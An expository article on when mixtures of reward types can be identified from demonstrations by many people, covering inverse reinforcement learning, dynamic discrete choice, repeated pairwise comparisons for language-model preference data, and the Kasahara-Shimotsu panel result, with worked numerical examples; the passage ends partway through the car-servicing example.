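# Identifiability of reward mixtures from demonstrations by many experts

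## What it means to recover reward types from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what people want from what they do. An observer records someone's choices, assumes that the person pursued some goal reasonably well, and infers a reward function, which gives each choice in each situation a number for how much the person values it. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, studying people who repeatedly choose among a few actions while considering the future. In the textbook case, the choices come from one person or from many people who want the same thing. Often, though, they come from many people who want different things, and nobody has recorded who wants what. The data are then a mixture, pooled from several types of people in unknown proportions. The mixture is identifiable if such data can determine what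 the types are, how common each one is and what reward each pursues.

Some drivers in a city want to arrive early, others want to avoid dangerous roads, and a company has records of the routes they took. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, reports that a team working on Google Maps used data of this kind from 110 million trips to fit a reward function for route preferences with 360 million parameters, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

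A model can predict overall traffic well without describing individual drivers well. Suppose that at one junction, half the drivers take the motorway nine times in ten and the other half take it one time in ten. Overall, the traffic splits evenly between the motorway and the side road. A single reward fitted to that split would make the two roads equally attractive, even though every driver prefers one of them.

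### One model with two names

Both fields describe the driver's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the driver is in a state $s$ (the junction, the hour, the traffic) and takes an action $a$ (the next road). The transition probability $f(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the immediate value of taking that road. It decreases mainly with travel time for a driver in a hurry and mainly with danger for a cautious one. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a reward one period later, so a driver with $\gamma$ near 0 takes the fast street even when it leads to a jam. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which economists call the conditional choice probability, is the probability of each action in each state.

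What connects reward to policy is the long-run value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} f(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_{a} \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

The driver then chooses by the softmax rule, which economists call logit:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

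The temperature $\lambda$ controls how noisy the choices are. If the motorway has a long-run value of 2 and the side road a value of 1, a driver takes the motorway 88 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$, 73 per cent at $\lambda = 1$, and 62 per cent at $\lambda = 2$. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of taking the better road approaches 1, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, it approaches one half.

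Economists and computer scientists derive these equations from different assumptions. In the economists' version, which goes back to a 1987 model by John Rust, the driver always picks the best option, but the observer can't see everything that affects an option's value, such as a child to collect or a dislike of one roundabout. The model adds such a private shock to the value of every action at every decision. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, then averaging over them gives exactly the softmax rule, with $\lambda$ as the scale of the shocks. In the machine-learning version there are no shocks. The driver deliberately varies their choices to maximise the discounted reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are.

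Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two stories describe the same model when the shocks average zero and $\lambda = 1$. Both lead to the same equation for $Q$, which has only one solution because each application of its right-hand side shrinks the difference between any two candidates by at least a factor of $\gamma$. Both stories therefore give the same policy and, on the same roads, the same distribution of routes. If the shocks do not average zero, every $Q$ value shifts by the same constant and the choices do not change. Rawat and Rust give the derivation for shocks of any scale. So no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the two stories.

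The two readings still differ in what they imply about people. Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone cares about the entropy of their own choices, and prefer the reading in which the observer lacks part of the information. This affects how to interpret a type with a high temperature. Such a type is usually described as having low rationality, because its choices track reward only loosely. On the reading Rawat and Rust prefer, the same drivers may have good reasons that location records don't contain.

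### The mixture

Let there be $M$ types of driver. Type $m$ makes up a share $w_m$ of the population and has its own reward $r_m$, discount factor $\gamma_m$ and temperature $\lambda_m$, which together produce its policy $\pi_m$. A driver's type is permanent, and the observer does not see it. The observer follows each driver for $T$ successive decisions, and $T$ is the panel length. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, write the probability of one driver's record as a sum over the types that the driver might belong to. With each type's choices depending on the current state alone, it reads:

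$$P(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, p_m(s_1,a_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} f_m(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi_m(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The term $p_m(s_1,a_1)$ is the type's initial distribution, the probability that a record starts with state $s_1$ and action $a_1$. It can differ between types because people were already driving before recording started, and cautious drivers are more likely to be on a quiet street at that point. The transition probabilities have the subscript $m$ for generality. When everyone drives on the same roads, these probabilities are the same for all types, and the observer can work them out from the pooled records without knowing each driver's type.

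Types leave a trace in the data only because the sum is outside the product. At the junction discussed earlier, half the drivers take the motorway nine times in ten and half take it one time in ten. Suppose each driver passes the junction twice under the same conditions. A fraction $0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.41$ take the motorway both times, and by symmetry another 0.41 take the side road both times, so 82 per cent of drivers repeat their choice. If every driver were indifferent, 50 per cent would repeat their choice, although the traffic counts at the junction would be identical.

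That trace disappears if the observer cannot tell which two trips belong to one driver, because pairing trips at random brings the rate of repetition back to 50 per cent. The econometric results are therefore stated in terms of the number of successive observations of one person. Ten short trajectories are ten pieces of evidence about one type only if the observer knows that one person produced them. In that case their probabilities multiply inside a single sum over types, $\sum_m w_m \prod_j P_m(\tau_j)$, where $P_m(\tau_j)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau_j$ for type $m$. Otherwise each trajectory has its own sum, $\prod_j \sum_m w_m P_m(\tau_j)$, and the panel is only as long as one trajectory. The panel length required depends on the setting and is sometimes surprisingly small.

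Knowing the person also helps only if the person's goal stays the same. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) consider a driver who wants to reach the shop safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. Each trip has its own type, so an observer who knows that the same driver made two trips learns nothing about whether they share a reward. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) make a similar choice for migrating white storks in *TRAIL-IRL*. They assign a class to each of 140 yearly tracks from 79 birds, so a bird may change class from one year to the next but not during a journey.

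Hidden types are older than inverse reinforcement learning. Heckman and Singer used them in 1984 to represent unobserved differences between people in duration models. Wolpin and Keane's *The Career Decisions of Young Men* (1995) fitted a model of schooling, work and occupation to 11 years of data on young American men, and Kasahara and Shimotsu cite the 1997 published version as an example of hidden types in labour economics. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues brought the idea to inverse reinforcement learning, grouping unlabelled trajectories by the reward that best explains them.

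### Separating the types, then inferring their rewards

Recovering the reward types means solving two problems that require different assumptions. The first is to recover the shares $w_m$ and policies $\pi_m$ from the pooled distribution $P$. For this, it is enough to assume that there are finitely many permanent types, each with its own stable way of choosing; drivers need not maximise anything. The second is to infer the reward, discount factor and temperature behind each policy $\pi_m$. This uses the whole model above, usually along with the assumption that drivers' beliefs about where each road leads match the actual transition probabilities. Even then, a policy alone does not determine the reward, because many rewards produce the same policy.

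Kasahara and Shimotsu recommend recovering the shares and each type's behaviour first, then the rewards. After the first step, they point out, the remaining problem is that of a population without hidden differences, which economists had already studied at length. They argue that suitable data remove the extra difficulty that, according to earlier work, hidden types add to identifying rewards, so that only the difficulty of the single-type problem remains. Zhu and colleagues state their theorem directly in terms of trajectories, rewards and temperatures, but their argument follows the same order. They use the frequencies of states and actions along a very long trajectory to recover the policy that produced it, then convert each policy into one reward and one temperature.

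One reason to estimate the types and their rewards together is that a shorter panel may then be enough to recover the types. Most applied work assumes a specific formula for the types' behaviour, with a few unknown parameters, and such a formula rules out many combinations of policies that would otherwise fit the pooled data. But a wrong formula distorts the types as well as their rewards, and Kasahara and Shimotsu note that economic theory often gives little guidance on which formula to choose.

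If behaviour is separated first, two groups of drivers with different rewards but the same policy count as one type, because records of their routes can't distinguish them. For example, doubling both a group's reward and its temperature leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the temperature to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. It also treats the discount factor as known, since recovering it from choices takes further assumptions or data. Both conventions are common when there is one type, but with several types they can hide differences in temperature or discount factor between the types.

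### Identified, and up to what

Identification concerns what an observer could learn without sampling error, so it comes before estimation, which tries to keep that error small. Suppose the observer follows an unlimited number of drivers for $T$ decisions each, and so knows the left-hand side of the mixture equation exactly. The shares and policies are identified if only one set of them on the right-hand side produces it. Zhu and colleagues state the same condition in terms of routes. For any two populations that really differ, some route of length $T$ must be more common in one than in the other. If two populations produce every route of that length equally often, observing more drivers for $T$ decisions will not distinguish them.

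Economists call an answer point-identified when it is the only one that fits the distribution, and set-identified, or partially identified, when several fit. The set can still be informative. Suppose an observer sees each driver pass through the junction only once, and half of them take the motorway. The drivers might all be indifferent, or half might always take the motorway and half never, but the observer can rule out two types who both take it more than half the time. Some conclusions hold across the entire set. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the difference in long-run value between two policies is the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so an observer can say how much better one way of driving is than another, by the drivers' own standards, without knowing which reward is the true one.

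A mixture can be identified only up to relabelling, because swapping the names of type 1 and type 2, along with their shares and policies, leaves the sum unchanged. Kasahara and Shimotsu observe that if no two shares are equal, the types can be numbered from rarest to most common, but this settles only the numbering. Descriptions such as "cautious" and "hurried" are added by the observer after looking at the recovered policies.

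Fitting software is a poor guide to whether reward types can be identified. The algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues takes the number of clusters as an input and returns that many clusters, each with a reward, whether or not the data are enough to identify them. A bad result may mean that the types are not identified, or only that the search failed. Programs of this kind improve the fit step by step from a starting guess and can stop at a local optimum, which is why Zhu and colleagues run theirs from many starting points.

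Knowing the mixture also does not always reveal an individual driver's type. In the junction example, if the shares and policies are known exactly, a driver who took the motorway on both passes has about a 99 per cent probability of being the motorway type. For a driver who took each road once, the probability is 50 per cent, and more data on other drivers will not change it. In simulations with ten actions per trajectory, Zhu and colleagues also found that more training trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved how well individual trajectories were sorted into classes. Longer trajectories improved both.

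## Binary comparisons from many raters: one, two or three answers per person

The simplest demonstration is a choice between two options. Companies that train language models collect many such choices by having raters read two replies to the same prompt, A and B, and mark the better one. The choice does not affect what the rater sees next, so transition probabilities and discount factors do not matter. A type's policy is a single number, its probability $p_m$ of choosing A. The panel length $T$ is the number of times each rater answers the same question.

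Suppose that raters consider the question afresh each time, so that a rater's answers are independent once the type is fixed. The probability that a randomly drawn rater answers A all $T$ times is then

$$\mu_T = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, p_m^{T}.$$

These numbers determine the probability of every other record. For example, a rater answers A and then B with probability $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. An observer who asks each rater $T$ times therefore learns only $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_T$, however many raters take part. The unknowns are $M$ probabilities and $M-1$ free shares, $2M-1$ in all.

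### Two populations that differ only at the third answer

In one population, 40 per cent of raters choose A with probability 0.8 and 60 per cent choose it with probability 0.3. In another, half choose A with probability 0.745 and half with probability 0.255, which is 0.5 plus and minus 0.245. Call them the uneven and the even population. In both, half of all single answers are A. In both, 31 per cent of raters answer A twice when asked twice:

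$$0.4 \times 0.8^2 + 0.6 \times 0.3^2 = 0.31, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.745^2 + 0.5 \times 0.255^2 \approx 0.31.$$

Infinitely many other two-type populations also fit those two figures. The type that leans towards A can make up anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent of raters. At the lower end, 19 per cent of raters always choose A and everyone else chooses it 38 per cent of the time. As in the road junction example, two answers per person still show that people differ, because identical raters would answer A twice only 25 per cent of the time.

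The third answer separates the two populations. The probability of three As is 0.221 in the uneven population and 0.215 in the even one.

| A answers out of three | Uneven population | Even population | Chance that such a rater in the uneven population leans towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.1% | 21.5% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 26.7% | 28.5% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 30.3% | 28.5% | 0.13 |
| 0 | 20.9% | 21.5% | 0.02 |

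An observer can solve for the types directly. Let $s$ be the sum of the two unknown probabilities and $q$ their product. Both probabilities satisfy $p^2 = sp - q$, and multiplying by $p$ gives $p^3 = sp^2 - qp$. Averaging each equation over the raters yields $\mu_2 = s\mu_1 - q$ and $\mu_3 = s\mu_2 - q\mu_1$, so

$$s = \frac{\mu_3 - \mu_1\mu_2}{\mu_2 - \mu_1^2} = \frac{0.221 - 0.155}{0.06} = 1.1, \qquad q = s\mu_1 - \mu_2 = 0.24.$$

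The roots of $z^2 - 1.1z + 0.24$ are 0.8 and 0.3, and the share of the first type is $(0.5-0.3)/(0.8-0.3) = 0.4$. Changing the third moment from 0.221 to 0.215 gives $s = 1$ and the even population. The method fails only when $\mu_2 = \mu_1^2$, which means that all raters behave alike and form a single type.

Detecting a difference of 0.006 takes many raters. Suppose we want a 5 per cent chance of wrongly classifying the even population as uneven, and an 80 per cent chance of correctly identifying the uneven one. A test that uses only the fraction of raters who answer A three times needs about 29,000 raters. Using the whole table reduces this to about 2,400, because each of the two middle rows differs by 1.8 percentage points between the populations.

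Estimating the shares from scratch also takes many raters. With 1,000 raters from the uneven population, the estimated share of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.06. If the types were more alike, with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.40 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, the same precision would take about 66 times as many raters. If each rater's type were visible, the original population would need only a sixteenth of the 1,000 raters.

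As with the drivers, we can know the population exactly and still be unsure which type each rater belongs to. In the uneven population, a rater who answered A three times belongs to the A-leaning type with probability 0.93, but for a rater who gave two As and one B the probability is only 0.58. The best possible rule assigns raters with two or three As to the A-leaning type and everyone else to the other type, and it misclassifies 17 per cent of raters. Asking each rater ten times would reduce this to about 4 per cent.

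### How many answers a given number of types requires

The example is a case of a general result. According to Kasahara and Shimotsu, Hall and Zhou proved in 2003 that three observations per person identify two types but two do not. The result also covers observations of different kinds, such as answers to three different questions, provided that the answers are independent given the type. With $T$ yes-or-no questions, there are $2^T$ possible records, whose probabilities sum to one, so the data give $2^T - 1$ numbers. The unknowns are one share and two probabilities per question, $2T+1$ in all. At $T=2$ there are three numbers for five unknowns, and at $T=3$ there are seven for seven. A question does not help if both types are equally likely to answer yes, because the answer then gives no information about the type.

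When one question is repeated, the order of the answers contains no information, and the count is $T$ numbers for $2M-1$ unknowns. Two types therefore need at least three answers, three types need five and four types need seven. That these numbers are also sufficient takes a short argument. Suppose that two populations of at most $M$ types each agree on $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{2M-1}$. Subtract one from the other. What remains is a list of at most $2M$ distinct probabilities $z_j$ with weights $c_j$, positive for one population and negative for the other, such that

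$$\sum_j c_j z_j^k = 0 \qquad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, 2M-1.$$

The case $k=0$ holds because the shares sum to one in both populations. Together, the cases give $2M$ linear equations in at most $2M$ weights. The powers of distinct numbers form an invertible matrix, so every weight is zero and the two populations are the same.

For every $M$, any population of $M$ types can be identified from $2M-1$ observations per person, but some populations cannot be identified from $2M-2$. Teicher had established this rule for repeated yes-or-no answers by the early 1960s, according to *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022). Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, extended it to observations of any kind, without assuming anything about how each type behaves. For yes-or-no answers, *Convergence of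 de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models* (2020) proves that no population of $M$ types can be identified from $2M-2$ answers or fewer, because infinitely many other populations fit equally well.

Offering more possible replies to each question reduces the number of answers needed from each person. Vandermeulen and Scott describe a 2009 result by Allman and colleagues that three observations per person identify any number of types if the types' distributions over the possible answers are linearly independent, meaning that no type's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Five types choosing among five or more replies can satisfy this condition. More than two types choosing between A and B cannot, because a distribution over two answers has only two entries. Kasahara and Shimotsu similarly reduce the number of observations needed by observing people in changing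 circumstances.

The rule assumes that the maximum number of types is known. A population in which 2/7 of the raters choose A with probability 0.2, half choose it with probability 0.5 and the remaining 3/14 choose it with probability 0.9 produces exactly the same three-answer table as the uneven population. A fourth answer would distinguish the two populations, since the probability of four As in a row is 0.172 in the three-type population and 0.169 in the uneven one. So three answers identify two types for an observer who already knows that there are at most two. A fourth answer lets the observer test that assumption, but four answers are too few to recover three types.

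The assumption that raters consider the question afresh each time is at least as important, and people who remember their earlier answer violate it. Suppose that every rater is indifferent between A and B but, when asked again, repeats the first answer without thinking 24 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. The probability of two As is $0.5 \times (0.24 + 0.76 \times 0.5) = 0.31$, the same as in the two populations above, although there is only one type of rater. Spacing out or disguising the repeats would help, but asking more raters would not.

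### What one label per rater leaves open

Datasets for training language models rarely contain several answers from one person to the same question. On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt and choose between the replies of two anonymous models. Its January 2024 dataset contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026). That is fewer than three votes per person on average, and since users write their own prompts, most votes answer different questions. The panel length for any one question is therefore usually one.

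With one answer per person, the observer learns only $\mu_1$. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes the same point more generally: comparison data encode only the pooled probability that one reply beats another, whatever process produced the answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out how much this leaves undetermined. It scores A as +1, B as −1 and no preference as 0, and assumes that a rater with no preference who must choose flips a fair coin. A question is then described by the average score, the variance of the average score between types (persistent disagreement, $\tau$), and the fraction of responses that express no preference ($\alpha$).

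When each rater is seen only once, a 50–50 split is compatible with every non-negative pair of values for which $\tau + \alpha \le 1$. The raters may all be equally torn ($\tau=0$, $\alpha=0$), form two opposed camps ($\tau=1$), or have no preference at all ($\alpha=1$). A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, offer the two camps different replies in the second, and ask a better question in the third, but can't determine from anonymous forced choices which response is right.

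Asking the same person twice identifies persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals $\tau/2$. In the uneven population, two different raters disagree 50 per cent of the time and a single rater 38 per cent of the time, so $\tau = 0.24$. An option to abstain identifies $\alpha$ directly. Their worst-case guarantee of acting correctly on one question with 95 per cent probability requires about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 single answers and 960 answers with an abstention option when $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each at least 0.1 away from the thresholds for action. In simulations they built to match the theory, 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough per question.

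However, repeated pairs do not identify the types, because the even population also has $\tau = 0.24$. With two answers per person we can separate stable disagreement from noise, but we need a third to find out who disagrees with whom and in what proportions.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) establishes a related limit on training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, adjusts a language model to fit comparisons as if they all came from a single reward. Correcting DPO for disagreement requires the variance, across types, of the difference in reward between two replies. The paper proves that no M-estimator, a class that covers most practical learning methods, can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous labels, so the estimate need not approach the true value as the dataset grows.

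Two labels from each rater are enough for an approximate correction. Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance of the reward difference across raters by dividing the excess of matching answers, $\mu_2 - \mu_1^2$, by the squared slope of the softmax curve at the average difference. With the temperature set to 1, this gives about $0.06/0.0625 = 0.96$ in both populations, while the true variance is 1.20 in the uneven population and 1.15 in the even one. The estimate is rough because the method treats the softmax curve as a straight line near the average.

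### Recovering the average without recovering the types

Many uses of human feedback don't require identifying the types. A developer who will release one model to everybody may only want to know which reply is better on average. Shirali and colleagues argue for this target because, under weak conditions, a weighted sum of the types' rewards is the only kind of aggregate that ranks replies the same way for all rewards compatible with the choices. Weighting every person equally then gives the average.

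For two options the softmax rule is called the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, a type that chooses A with probability $p$ has a reward difference between A and B of $\lambda \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $\lambda = 1$ for everybody, the two types in the uneven population have reward differences of 1.39 and −0.85, and the average over raters is $0.4 \times 1.39 - 0.6 \times 0.85 \approx 0.046$ in favour of A. In the even population the average is zero. The mirror image of the uneven population, in which 60 per cent of raters choose A with probability 0.7 and 40 per cent with probability 0.2, has an average of −0.046, in favour of B. In all three populations, the probability that one answer is A is 0.50 and the probability that two answers from the same rater are both A is 0.31, so an observer with two answers per rater cannot tell which reply is better on average.

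Shirali and colleagues prove that when each person gives only one answer, the ranking by average reward cannot be learned without information about the annotators. This holds for at least two types of annotator and any continuous rule linking rewards to choices. Standard methods instead rank replies by Borda count, which is a reply's chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. The two rankings differed on a survey question about buying an electric car, put to 5,101 people. Shirali and colleagues estimated a reward for each of three political groups. Borda count ranked the third of the four possible answers highest, although no group preferred it, while the average reward favoured "not at all likely". Borda count also depends on how often each alternative appears in the comparisons, and changing these frequencies altered the ranking for 306 of 1,519 survey questions.

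Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss in average utility in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Their users have utilities between 0 and 1 and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule with a sharpness $\beta$, the inverse of the temperature. In an example with $\beta = 5$ and many replies, one special reply has utility 1 for about 20 per cent of users, who get nothing from the others. The remaining 80 per cent get nothing from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. Every reply then beats every other exactly half the time, although the special reply has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others 0.08. The minority's strong preference counts for little because a user can do no more than choose the same reply nearly every time.

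With one comparison per user, no rule can find the special reply except by luck, even with unlimited users. Gölz and colleagues prove that for large numbers of replies, no rule can guarantee to come closer to the best average than a factor of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta=5$. They also show that this factor is attainable. Nash learning, a method that looks for a mixture of replies that wins at least half the time against any alternative, achieves it. So anonymous comparisons support a guarantee about average utility, though a loose one, and they do so without revealing a single type.

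Their lower bound for two or more comparisons per user is weaker because it covers only rules that give little weight to a reply that loses to every other by majority vote. These include most sensible voting rules and standard training from human feedback. But they note that a more elaborate rule could find the special reply from the correlations within each user's answers, since the 20 per cent who love it choose it repeatedly.

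Aiyer and Shao (October 2026) study how many repeats such a rule needs, with no limit on the number of types. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in average utility between two of the models that an observer wants to rank, and let each sampled person compare the same pair on the same task $d$ times. Aiyer and Shao show that the necessary and sufficient $d$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$. A naive method that estimates each person's utility difference by maximum likelihood and averages the estimates needs $d$ to grow at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$. This method confines each estimate to the possible range, so the estimate for a person with an extreme preference can only err towards the middle of the range, and averaging over people does not remove this bias.

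The better methods rest on a series:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The probability that the first $k$ answers are all A is $p^k$, so $d$ answers per person allow an unbiased estimate of the first $d$ terms. The neglected terms shrink exponentially. In the uneven population the first two terms average to zero, so two answers did not help. The running total is 0.004 after three terms, 0.016 after five and 0.037 after ten, and it converges to 0.046.

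Aiyer and Shao prove that no method does better by constructing pairs of populations that agree on their first $d$ moments but have averages of opposite sign. The uneven population and its mirror image are such a pair for $d=2$. One of their algorithms reduces the number of comparisons further by drawing the number of repeats at random for each person and giving more weight to the later terms, which fewer people reach. In their simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person on average, although a few people had to answer many more.

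The logarithmic rate holds for a fixed and known $\beta$, and its constant depends heavily on that value. Aiyer and Shao give an explicit bound on the error from the neglected terms for the random-repeat algorithm. For $\Delta = 0.05$, 14 repeats satisfy their requirement at $\beta = 1$, but about 450 are needed to satisfy it at $\beta = 5$. Because this is an upper bound, fewer may be enough, but 450 is far more than the two or three answers that a logarithmic rate might suggest. The assumption that everyone shares one $\beta$ also matters, because choices identify rewards only relative to the temperature. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give a similar example, in which an annotator who always pays attention and prefers one response with 60 per cent probability produces the same distribution of answers as one who always prefers that response but pays attention only 20 per cent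 of the time and otherwise guesses.

Three answers per person identify a population of two types. If everyone also has the same known temperature, they determine the population's average utility, however small the gap in average utility between alternatives. Without a limit on the number of types, no fixed number of answers per person identifies the population, and the number needed to rank alternatives by average utility grows as the gap shrinks.

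Other assumptions can replace the repeats. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias recover the average in *The Sign Estimator* (2026) by assuming a form of symmetry in how users' utilities differ. Intuitively, if the reward differences are spread evenly around their average, the majority vote has the same sign as that average, and one anonymous answer per person is enough. In the uneven population, where symmetry fails, the vote is tied even though the average reward difference is not zero.

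An observer who already knows the raters' types can also skip estimating each type's rewards. Shirali and colleagues ask one rater of each type the same question and keep only the cases in which all agree. If two equally common types choose A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, they agree on A 24 per cent of the time and on B 14 per cent. The logarithm of that ratio, 0.54, is exactly the sum of the two types' reward differences. The other 62 per cent of the data are discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that converges to the right answer must discard the cases of disagreement.

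### Rankings and menus

A rater who ranks several replies at once supplies several linked comparisons, so a ranking can partly replace additional answers from the same person. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which the rater picks a favourite by the softmax rule, then picks again from the remaining replies. *MoPLEx* (2026), building on a 2016 theorem by Zhao and colleagues, shows that rankings of $m$ replies cannot identify $k$ types when $m \le 2k-1$, a limit similar to the one for repeated answers. Two types therefore need rankings of at least four replies, and three types need at least six. In the paper's synthetic experiment, pairwise comparisons did no better than random guessing at recovering three or four types.

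Above the limit, the guarantee is usually generic. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, distinguishes strict identifiability, in which every population has a unique explanation, from generic identifiability, in which a randomly drawn population almost surely has one, though exceptions can exist. Rankings generically identify two types with six items and up to six types with eight items.

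Comparisons of many different pairs may also identify the mixture, even if nobody answers twice. If each type has one score per item, two types and $n$ items involve $2n-1$ unknowns, while the pooled data contain $n(n-1)/2$ win rates, which exceed the unknowns once there are at least five items. This does not guarantee identifiability, and the review reports a construction by Zhao and Xia showing that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are not strictly identifiable. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) therefore studies generic identifiability for two types.

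Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use this approach with language models as the demonstrators. They asked each of seven models to choose between all pairs of 50 items, many times over, and fitted a mixture in which every answer comes from one of several hidden rankings. Fifty items give 1,225 pairs, while a mixture of five rankings has about 250 unknowns. Because such a model might still not be identifiable, they tested it on synthetic data. Recovery was good with up to four rankings and worse with five. The test covers only the populations they simulated, and it assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula is right for each ranking.

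In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that training should use preferences over three replies when human raters differ in unobserved ways. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises their reason, which is that binary labels can mix the signals of different subpopulations so that they can't be separated without additional structure. By the count in *MoPLEx*, three replies to a single prompt would still be too few to identify two Plackett–Luce types from rankings, so the additional structure has to come partly from how preferences carry over between prompts.

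If people choose without noise, repeating a question adds no information, so only the choice of menus matters. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, studies this case. A type there is a set of rankings that the investigator treats alike, and the aim is to learn a person's type from their choices while learning nothing else about their ranking. For example, an investigator can learn which of several products a person likes best, or whether they would rather buy none, by offering all the options in one menu. Offering each product in a separate menu with the option of buying nothing shows which products the person finds acceptable. But with three or more products, no set of menus can identify a person's two best acceptable products without also revealing something else about the ranking.

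## Short panels of people in changing circumstances: the Kasahara–Shimotsu result

If people face the same question every time, an observer needs $2M-1$ answers from each person to identify $M$ types. Most demonstrators, though, choose in changing circumstances, and types that act alike in one situation often act differently in another. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, used such differences to prove that three successive observations per person can identify many types. Their theorem does not assume a formula for how choices depend on circumstances.

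Suppose an observer follows a large number of car owners for three years. Each year a garage records whether the car is sound or worn, and the owner decides whether to have it serviced. The observer does not know that 40 per cent of owners are careful and have a worn car serviced with probability 0.8, while the other 60 per cent are casual and do so with probability 0.3. The probability that the car is sound and the owner has it serviced in the first year is 0.5 for a careful owner and 0.2 for a casual one.

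The theorem makes three assumptions. An owner's decision depends on the owner's type and the car's present condition, but not on last year's decision. The car can be in either condition next year, whatever its condition and the owner's decision this year. Given the car's condition and whether it is serviced, the transition probabilities are the same for both types of owner.

### Dividing out the transitions

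As in the driving example, the observer can get the transition probabilities from the pooled records. Say that 25 per cent of serviced sound cars are worn a year later, and 40 per cent of serviced worn cars are still worn. Consider the record of an owner who has a sound car serviced in the first year and a worn car serviced in each of the next two. Its frequency in the population is

$$\big(0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.3^2\big) \times 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.01388.$$

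Dividing by $0.25 \times 0.4$ leaves 0.1388, which depends only on the owners. In general, for three periods,

$$\tilde P = \frac{P(s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,s_3,a_3)}{f(s_2 \mid s_1,a_1)\, f(s_3 \mid s_2,a_2)} = \sum_{m} w_m\, p_m(s_1,a_1)\,\pi_m(a_2 \mid s_2)\,\pi_m(a_3 \mid s_3).$$

After the division, the numbers describe what owners would do if someone else had set the condition of their cars in years two and three. This matters because the condition of a car depends partly on its owner's earlier choices. Careful owners have their cars serviced more often, so they may own fewer worn cars, and the raw service rate for worn cars would then give careful owners too little weight.

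The division works only because the transition probabilities are the same for every type, so they factor out of the sum. If careful owners also drove more gently, each type would have its own transition probabilities inside the sum, and the observer would not know what to divide by. Kasahara and Shimotsu's theorem for that case requires six observations per person.

### Adding up parts of the record

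The observer next sums $\tilde P$ over the parts of the record to be ignored. Summing over everything that could have happened in the first year gives the probability that an owner would have a worn car serviced in both later years, which is $0.4 \times 0.8^2 + 0.6 \times 0.3^2 = 0.31$. Summing over the third-year decision as well gives the probability that an owner would have a worn car serviced in a single year, which is 0.5. The observer then repeats the sums for records that start with a sound car and a service. Kasahara and Shimotsu call the resulting quantities lower-dimensional submodels.

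| Records included | No later decision | Worn car serviced once | Worn car serviced twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Those starting with a sound car and a service | 0.32 | 0.196 | 0.1388 |

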